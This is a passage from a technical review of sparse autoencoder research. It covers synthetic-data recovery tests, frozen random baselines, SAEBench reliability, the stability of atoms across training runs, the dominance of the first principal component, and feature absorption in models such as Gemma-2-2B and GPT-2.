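Artificial data with known features can test whether an autoencoder finds the right directions, which randomising the network can't. In 2022, the Conjecture team recovered nearly all of 512 known features from such data, but with only two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity.

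They tested four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains a series of nested dictionaries. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 samples to 1 in 16. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but missed most of the features. TopK recovered 43% of them and the others only 7–9%, almost all among the most common.

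The 7–9% figure sounds worse than it is, because with these frequencies, an autoencoder that finds only the most common 8% of features has still found those responsible for about 55% of all activations. But it would miss rare features, such as a model's knowledge of an obscure subject.

The artificial data are also very crowded. To recover k active atoms out of m, compressed sensing needs roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, which is about 102 for these data, slightly more than the 100 available. With the settings that Korznikov and colleagues later used for Google's Gemma-2-2B (160 active atoms out of 73,728, in 2,304 dimensions), it needs about 980, less than half the number available. A real network could be easier in this respect, although nobody knows how many features it has. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, since TopK solved the version with equal frequencies.

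### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Real activations come without a list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms are random vectors that never change. The encoder learns as usual when to activate each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms start as random vectors and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
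- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder reads random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

In the main comparison, the best of these baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with a single atom, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had learned the network's features, the baselines should have done much worse.

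The editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of the coefficients for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language people speak there as French. The score is the average of how often edits change the intended answer and how often they leave the other answers unchanged.

The following results are for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

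| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

All three baselines can still learn a good deal. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each atom is active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that. An atom with a random direction can therefore score well on those tests if the encoder activates it for a sensible category of inputs. Random atoms can also reconstruct a fair amount, because a dictionary with 32 times as many atoms as dimensions gives the encoder many combinations to use.

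The atoms of the frozen decoder in the table are also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the real activations, which is the same information that PCA uses. Atoms drawn evenly from all directions explained only 43% of the variance, compared with 57% for the atoms in the table.

The frozen encoder is the strictest test for interpretability and probing, because random directions determine which texts can activate each atom. With tens of thousands of them, some will match any given concept by chance, and the probe uses the best match. A randomly chosen atom is less likely to match a concept, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's atoms scored above 0.7 on interpretability. A researcher who looks only at the best atoms will therefore find good examples even in this baseline. One readable atom from the baselines responded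 to future events and deadlines, and another to words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

The soft-frozen decoder came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that autoencoders get most of their accuracy through what they call lazy training, in which random atoms are only slightly adjusted.

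### How random are the baselines?

A minimum similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. An atom that keeps a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to point exactly at a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct for random feature directions, but an atom can respond to a feature without pointing exactly at it.

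The reconstruction results support this objection. Fixed atoms drawn evenly from all directions explained 43% of the variance. Letting them turn by up to 37 degrees, the most that the limit of 0.8 allows, raised this to 79%, which is more than four fifths of the improvement from full training. These small turns evidently contain much of what the autoencoder learns.

Stricter limits weaken the objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned part of an atom can be at most about 0.31, and explained variance fell to 69%. But the scores were 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for single-atom probing, not far below those with the looser limit. Good scores on those two tests seem to require little of what full training adds to the directions.

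The headline probing score came from the frozen decoder, while the other two headline figures came from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.13 lower than the trained autoencoder on probing with five atoms, and the frozen decoder scored 0.17 lower on editing. Across all the baselines, layers and models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for single-atom probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

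Some of the ties in editing mean very little. The score averages how well an edit changes the right fact and how well it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.53 for the trained autoencoder. In these cases the trained autoencoder scores barely better than an edit that does nothing, so a random one can hardly do much worse. The editing comparison is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma.

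These objections limit what the baselines show about autoencoders, but the scores are still weak evidence on their own. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. An interpretability score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a heavily restricted autoencoder gets 0.87, so the margin over a baseline is more useful than the score.

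### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Small gaps between trained and frozen autoencoders could also mean that the tests are too crude to detect a real difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark set for sparse autoencoders.

He first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For probing with one atom, two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The probing gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder above is 0.029 (before rounding), so a single run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order. The threshold is 0.016 for the interpretability score and 0.004 for sae-probes, a newer probing test that uses 113 data sets instead of 5.

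A test must measure the right thing as well as be repeatable. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of which could be active only together with others. He then compared the autoencoders' test scores with how well they had recovered the features. On tasks that the autoencoders should have been able to do, probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the quality of the atoms. But probing stops being informative well before recovery is perfect. With 16 atoms per probe, nearly every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between its atoms and the matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

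Two other tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example from data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the atoms most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP removes the atoms that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that the classifiers for other classes still work. At the standard setting, the correlation between the TPP score and the quality of the atoms was −0.03. On real activations from Gemma, both scores fell during training when the tests removed the 500 most relevant atoms, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

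The remaining tests can distinguish very different designs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on many of the tests a different variant scored best in each round. For variants this similar, the rankings from different tests had an average correlation of only 0.08. A slightly better score from one training run is therefore probably very weak evidence that a new design is better.

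The recovery failures described earlier could depend partly on training settings. Korznikov and colleagues tested their autoencoders on the same artificial benchmark and got average similarities of only 0.31 to 0.50 for the three designs other than TopK. Chanin followed the benchmark's recommended training settings. The two studies' results may differ partly because of the settings and partly because the studies match atoms to features in different ways.

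The interpretability score and RAVEL both need real text, so neither can run on artificial activations. The frozen baselines are one of the few checks available for them. Running the same baselines on sae-probes would be useful, because it is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.03.

### A transformer with known neurons

Artificial activations might be unlike those of any real network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead trained a language model with known features on short children's stories. The model has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. For each token, a TopK rule lets only the eight most active neurons in each MLP layer through.

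Such a layer is close to an ideal case for sparse coding on real language, because its output is exactly a sparse sum of eight neurons' output vectors, with non-negative strengths. Its neurons also have an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the middle layer, with the correct number of atoms and eight active at a time. Its reconstruction error was under 4%, but the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between the neurons' output vectors and the atoms was only 0.465. Random atoms would score about 0.24. The autoencoder beat random atoms, but most of its atoms were not close to the output vectors that the layer adds up.

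A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, did much better, with an MMCS of 0.709 and an error of about 1%. It stayed ahead with other numbers of active atoms and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the transcoder having to imitate what the layer does, whereas an autoencoder can reconstruct the output from convenient directions that didn't produce it.

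The poor result could also be due to the autoencoder's encoder rather than to sparse coding itself. A neuron's strength is a simple function of the layer's input, and a transcoder's encoder has nearly the same form as that function. An autoencoder has to work out the strengths from the output alone, where 8,192 vectors overlap in 256 dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a single-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code in such a case, even with the right dictionary. Running a classical sparse coding algorithm on the same outputs would help show whether the encoder is at fault.

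The experiment covers one layer of a tiny model that its makers forced to be sparse. Ordinary MLP layers don't have such convenient units, and a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream has no single layer to reproduce. Still, even though the right directions existed and the autoencoder had the correct settings, a low reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether it had found them.

### The network's own neurons

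An MLP layer already has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, with input directions, a nonlinear function and output directions. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ran SAEBench on the MLP neurons themselves. They also tried a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token. These are some of their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

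| Directions | Interpretability | Probing | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders have only a limited advantage, but the advantage looks larger when scores are compared with those of neurons with random weights. These random neurons already score 0.68 on interpretability (last row of the table). Trained neurons do better than their reputation suggests, but they score only 0.03 above the random ones, while the autoencoder scores 0.10 above them. Trained neurons do better by this standard in Llama-3.1-8B, where they score 0.10 above the random ones, compared with 0.16 for the autoencoder.

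Keeping only the ten strongest neurons almost closes the interpretability gap between ordinary neurons and the autoencoder, so part of the autoencoder's advantage comes from ignoring weak activations. But the ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance and do worse on probing than random neurons without that limit. An autoencoder gets about the same interpretability score while keeping 70% of the variance.

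One of the researchers also judged 50 directions of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each one most. The researcher found a concept, as opposed to a surface pattern such as a particular word, in 9 of the 50 autoencoder atoms and 8 of the 50 neurons. Another 35 atoms and 36 neurons had no clear pattern. The transcoder had fewer unclear directions, at 23, but more of its readable ones were surface patterns. The small differences are not meaningful with one annotator and samples of 50, but the large number of unreadable atoms is hard to reconcile with an interpretability score of 0.78.

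The ten texts that activate a neuron most can also make it look simpler than it is. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer with 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical ordinary neuron's activity. One ordinary neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after the word "own" and expressions of time after "upon". Someone who saw only its strongest activations might notice just one of the four.

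Ye and colleagues also found that different methods often produce different readable directions. In Gemma, 66% of the transcoder's atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron's output vector, and only 3% had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron's. The transcoder may have separated directions that the neurons mix together, or it may have learned directions that the layer doesn't use. Tests that only measure when an atom is active can't distinguish between these explanations.

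### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

A linear probe is a simpler tool for finding a concept chosen in advance. It is a classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on activation vectors from labelled examples. It finds one direction that separates, say, French text from other text, and it can use every dimension of the activations instead of a few atoms.

A good dictionary should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful atoms has less chance to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Chanin's summary of their case study, probes on autoencoder atoms did worse than plain logistic regression with little data, with wrong labels, and with test data that differed from the training data. He also cites a comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which steering a model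 with autoencoder atoms worked less well than prompting it or steering it with the difference between its average activations with and without a concept.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in 2025 on a safety-related probing task, and said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. These results matter more than a low benchmark score because they concern tasks people would want to use the atoms for. They are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect or control a concept when labelled examples are available.

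Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that their main purpose is to discover unknown concepts, not to detect known ones. A linear probe can only be trained to detect a concept that someone has already labeled. Nobody would have trained one for unit conversions in BERT, or for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, because nobody knew that the model might represent such things separately. Sparse coding produces candidates like these without labels. On this view, it is unsurprising that logistic regression, which is given the labels, is better at detecting known concepts.

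This reply is right about what probes can do. A probe is trained with information that the autoencoder never had, so the comparison doesn't show that the dictionary is worthless. The reply also suggests a sensible way to use both tools. A person can use the dictionary to find a concept, collect labelled examples of it, and train a probe on them to detect it more reliably.

But discovery is harder to test than detection because there are no labelled examples to check the results against. A bad discovery tool can still produce a plausible list of concepts, so random baselines matter more here. Frozen autoencoders also produced atoms for abstract concepts, so a list of surprising concepts isn't enough to show that training found them in the network.

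The relevant comparison would count how many real, previously unknown concepts each method finds for the same effort. The blind check by Ye and colleagues comes closest, although it wasn't designed for this purpose. It found concepts in 18% of atoms and 16% of neurons. The autoencoder had 16,384 atoms and the layer 9,216 neurons, so at those rates about 2,900 atoms and 1,500 neurons would have a concept. Some of the atoms probably repeat one another, and the samples are far too small for a firm estimate. Still, a dictionary could usefully supplement the neurons by offering more candidates, even if its individual atoms are no easier to read.

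## Does a second run find the same directions?

If a direction is a property of the network and not just of the search that found it, a second search should find it again. SVD of a fixed matrix always gives the same singular vectors, apart from their signs and any ties between singular values. The directions a sparse autoencoder learns, however, depend on its random starting atoms, as in the triangle example. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that runs that disagree badly can't all be recovering a real network's true features, even though nobody knows what those features are.

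### How many atoms recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They compared the two dictionaries in two steps:

1. Pair every atom in one dictionary with a different atom in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Do this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions.
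2. Count an atom as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, but random directions would hardly ever be that similar. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 random atoms would have a similarity of about 0.15.

With dictionaries of that size, 42% of the atoms were shared between runs for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 atoms. Training more autoencoders only slowly increased the share of atoms found in at least one other run. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical dictionary's atoms still appeared in none of the other eight.

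Many of the unshared atoms were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, although its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The unshared atoms could also mean that each run finds a different part of a very long list of features. The slow decline with more runs fits either explanation.

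Agreement between runs depends a good deal on the settings. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more active atoms per token, and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of atoms in both runs. The matching rule matters less, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same count when they took each atom's most similar counterpart, as later studies do.

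### Unstable atoms in a stable subspace

Two runs can show only whether an atom recurred once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each atom reappears. They call an atom stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. The average atom reappeared about 75% of the time, and relatively few were in the middle. These are some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 atoms:

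| Autoencoder | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable atoms in the main TopK dictionary until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Larger values of k may make atoms less stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of atoms were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. This is likely because a larger k allows more ways of dividing the same activation among atoms.

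In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of atoms from the reconstruction, taking four unstable atoms for every stable one because unstable atoms are active less often. Removing the stable atoms still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable atoms and 11% of those for stable ones.

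An unstable atom might be noise, or two runs might have produced different axes for the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by applying SVD to the unstable atoms from one run. The leading singular vectors also approximated the unstable atoms from other runs well, so the subspace was more consistent across runs than its axes were.

Some of this agreement is expected by chance. The unstable atoms have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) equal to about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length on average.

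In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues put 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on their plane more than expected by chance. Crowding in a small subspace can therefore cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable atom in a real model.

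### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan found a different cause of disagreement, which affects few atoms but includes the ones a researcher is most likely to examine. It begins with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write them, and later attention heads attend strongly to the tokens that carry them, which are called attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to move puts its weight on a token where it has little effect.

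A few extreme tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens have a component of 100 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If the variance along all other orthogonal directions adds up to 3, this direction accounts for 99/102, or 97%, of the total.

In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 held about 70–99.9% of the variance. The share varies widely within a model. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it stays at about 4–5%, so training creates the high share.

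The network's predictions depend on this direction, but mostly on its average value at each token position rather than on information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its overall average in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they replaced it with the average for the same token position, the loss stayed at 2.60. The same was nearly true of GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the loss still rose from 2.58 to 4.44 with the position average.

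PC1's share also depends on the sample of text. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced it from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan mostly used texts of at most 128 tokens, where first tokens are common. When they tested a published autoencoder for Pythia-160M on longer contexts, PC1's share fell from 88% at 128 tokens to 33% at 2,049.

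### Many ways to rebuild one direction

PC1 itself is well defined, but a TopK autoencoder can represent it in infinitely many ways. Let PC1 be (1, 0), and let an activation vector be (a, 0) with a > 0. One atom along PC1 reproduces it with a coefficient of a. So do two atoms at 60 degrees to PC1, on opposite sides:

a(1/2, √3/2) + a(1/2, −√3/2) = (a, 0)

The parts of the two atoms outside PC1 cancel, so the pair can lean towards any direction perpendicular to PC1, and a real residual stream has hundreds of these. If a second run ends up with a different perpendicular direction, its atoms have a similarity of 1/4 with those of the first run, far below 0.7. Both solutions have zero error as long as k is at least 2, and TopK does not favor either.

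An L1 penalty favors the single atom, because its coefficient is a, while the coefficients of the slanted pair add up to 2a (or a/cos θ for an angle θ from PC1).

The cancellation also makes each atom look more important than it is. If we remove one atom of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (a/2, √3a/2) or its mirror image. The squared error is a²/4 + 3a²/4 = a², and three quarters of it lies outside PC1, where the correct value is zero. Removing both atoms gives the same squared error.

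Delisle and Tan tested this in trained autoencoders by removing only the part of each important atom's contribution that lies outside PC1. In the four models they highlight, removing that part caused 88–100% of the average damage caused by removing the whole atom.

### The most important atoms recur least

Delisle and Tan ranked the atoms by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted an atom as matched if another run had an atom with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important atoms had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. Qwen and three Pythia models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for a smaller share of the variance, about 90% of the top 50 had a match.

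The atoms responsible, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, are partly aligned with PC1, with a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recur. Five of the ten dictionaries also have one or two atoms close to PC1, and these recur in every run.

Across the whole dictionary, however, importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. In GPT-2, 60% of the 300 most important atoms recur, compared with 47% of all atoms. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable atoms mattered more. Their TopK autoencoder explained only 89% of the variance in GPT-2, which suggests that PC1 did not dominate their activations in the same way.

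The ranking also depends on how one removes an atom. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active coefficient with another positive value from the same atom, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did. Ignoring the loss at the first token position had a similar effect in GPT-2, raising the share from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. The figure of 47 out of 50 is therefore a reason for caution about one common method, ranking atoms by zero ablation on short texts.

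### How variance explained hides errors

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share of it along PC1, so that PC1 has variance w₁V and everything else has (1 − w₁)V. The reconstruction error splits in the same way, into a squared error E₁ along PC1 and E₂ outside it. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU (total) = (E₁ + E₂)/V

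while outside PC1 it is

FVU (outside PC1) = E₂/((1 − w₁)V)

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, since a mistake there would be very costly. If we set E₁ to zero and divide the second fraction by the first, E₂ and V cancel and leave

FVU (outside PC1) / FVU (total) = 1/(1 − w₁)

In GPT-2, w₁ is 0.9685, so the factor is about 32, and a total error of 0.44% corresponds to an error of 14% outside PC1. The factor is largest in Qwen, at about 890. Qwen's autoencoder explains 99.96% of all variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Copying the PC1 component alone would explain 99.89% of all variance. Delisle and Tan checked the formula on nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

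This problem is smaller in published dictionaries than the Qwen example suggests, because many developers normalise the activations or leave out extreme ones. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders and for Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the error outside PC1 is typically only 2–5% higher than the total error. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for newer Gemma models, it is about twice the total error. The ratio is low for the OpenAI dictionaries because of normalisation. When measured on the original activations, the error outside PC1 for the same GPT-2 dictionary is about 11 times the total error.

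### Handling PC1 separately

The first remedy adds an L1 term to the TopK loss. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 atoms that recur across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The argument about coefficient sizes explains only part of this, because the number of atoms partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300. Separate runs now mostly found the same ones. The penalty needs careful tuning, because in another set of GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings, the same penalty weight left almost all atoms in the dictionary inactive.

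The other remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, uses PCA directly:

1. Subtract the mean activation and compute PC1.
2. Remove each activation vector's component along PC1.
3. Train the sparse autoencoder on what remains.
4. Add the PC1 component and the mean back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model.

In the seven models where the top 50 atoms had recurred less often than the average atom, bypass raised the share of top atoms that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the others. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction damaged its predictions 44% less than it did without bypass. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to compensate, 68–99% of the improvement in reconstruction remained in the four models where they tested this.

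Part of the gain comes from freeing atoms for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active atoms in the ordinary autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were partly aligned with PC1.

Here SVD corrects a fault in sparse coding. PC1 is dense and much larger than everything else, which suits a method that looks for the direction of greatest variance. In Pythia-160M, PC1 has 92% of the variance and PC2 less than 1%, and this large gap protects the first singular vector from sampling error. The case for SVD applies only to that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed more components from Pythia-160M, the share of the top 50 that recur rose from 4% with none removed to 86% with one and 90% with two, then fell to 74% with twenty.

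With an existing dictionary, a researcher can rank only the atoms whose squared similarity to PC1 is below 0.01. This excludes at most 4% of the atoms, and the top 50 then recur about as often as they do after retraining.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the new top 50 are more useful. They picked five atoms from each list and copied their coefficients between sentences with singular and plural subjects to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original top 50, but it worked 32% of the time with the filtered list and 37.5% with bypass. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 and Qwen, and no list worked in Pythia-160M, so a better ranking doesn't guarantee atoms that control the behaviour.

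Many of the dictionary's other atoms still differ between runs after filtering or bypass. With bypass, 44–68% of all atoms recur, about the same as without it in most models. PC1 therefore explains why the top of the ranking was so unreliable, but not why a third to a half of the dictionary changes between runs.

### What agreement is evidence of

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use consistency between runs as a standard measure for sparse autoencoders. This consistency can distinguish a trained network from a random one, which readability scores often fail to do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share of the dictionary collapsed when GPT-2 had random weights.

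High agreement can also come with a worse reconstruction. As Delisle and Tan increased the L1 weight for Pythia-1.4B, the share of all atoms that recur rose from 62.5% to 93%, but the variance left unexplained outside PC1 rose from 23% to 54%. Dictionaries that keep only the easiest patterns will match closely from run to run, so agreement scores are comparable only at similar reconstruction error.

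Even if every run finds the same directions, those directions might not be features. In the triangle with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, SVD returns (0, 1) from every large sample, although no feature lies along it. Sparse coding can make repeatable mistakes too. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes artificial data in which one feature tends to occur with others. The autoencoder added a little of that feature's direction to the atoms for the others. When the feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the autoencoder subtracted a little of its direction. Because the correlation is in the data, it pushes every run toward the same mistake. In the extreme case, where two features always occur together, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them.

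A better test for mistakes of this kind would be to train the second autoencoder on different text, especially text in which the suspected features appear separately. The runs must also start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so some of the agreement others had reported between its layers may come from the shared seed.

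An atom that does not recur may still belong to a subspace that both runs found. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by the atoms most aligned with PC1, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. In Qwen the average score between runs was 0.36, against 0.04 for random subspaces of the same size. In GPT-2 it was 0.68 against 0.59, a much smaller margin. For a group of atoms like Qwen's, it makes more sense to test the effect of the whole subspace than to interpret each atom separately.

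## What kinds of structure do both methods miss?

SVD and sparse coding both describe each activation vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions. SVD assumes these directions are orthogonal, and sparse coding assumes only a few are active in each vector. If a network's features don't fit these assumptions, collecting more data or repeating the training won't help, because the same error will recur each time.

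### Features that imply other features

Sparse coding has trouble with nested features, where one feature occurs only with another. For example, every text about algebra is also about maths. Suppose a network represents these properties as orthogonal unit vectors, m for maths and a for algebra, each at strength 1. The activation vector is then m + a for a text about algebra and m for a text about any other maths.

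If the dictionary has a separate atom for each property, the code for algebra has two coefficients of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2. A merged atom, (m + a)/√2, can represent the same vector with a single coefficient of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which the maths atom is inactive on algebra. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them.

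An ordinary encoder can learn this. If the maths unit reads along m − a, it outputs 1 for m and 0 for m + a. If the algebra unit reads along a with a weight of √2, it outputs 0 for m and √2 for m + a. TopK creates a similar incentive, because the merged atom takes up one of the k places, while two separate atoms would take up two.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and reproduced it with four orthogonal features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the rarer feature's atom became a mixture of the two, and the common feature's atom stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present.

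PCA fails differently on such data. With maths at 25% and algebra at 5%, the first two principal components lie about 14 degrees away from m and a, so neither component matches a feature. PC1 still responds to algebra, because PCA has no threshold that could set that response to zero.

Chanin and colleagues used first letters as the test case in a real model, because every word's first letter is known. One atom in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary responds to most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not to "short". Another atom responds to "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main atom's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing this atom hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than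 zeroing any other atom did. After they removed the probe's direction from the atom, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

They then looked for absorption in hundreds of published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and in some of their own for two smaller models, and found it in every one. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts a word as absorbed if three conditions hold:

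1. The probe recognises the first letter, but all the main atoms for that letter are silent.
2. One other atom affects the model's answer clearly more than the rest.
3. That atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

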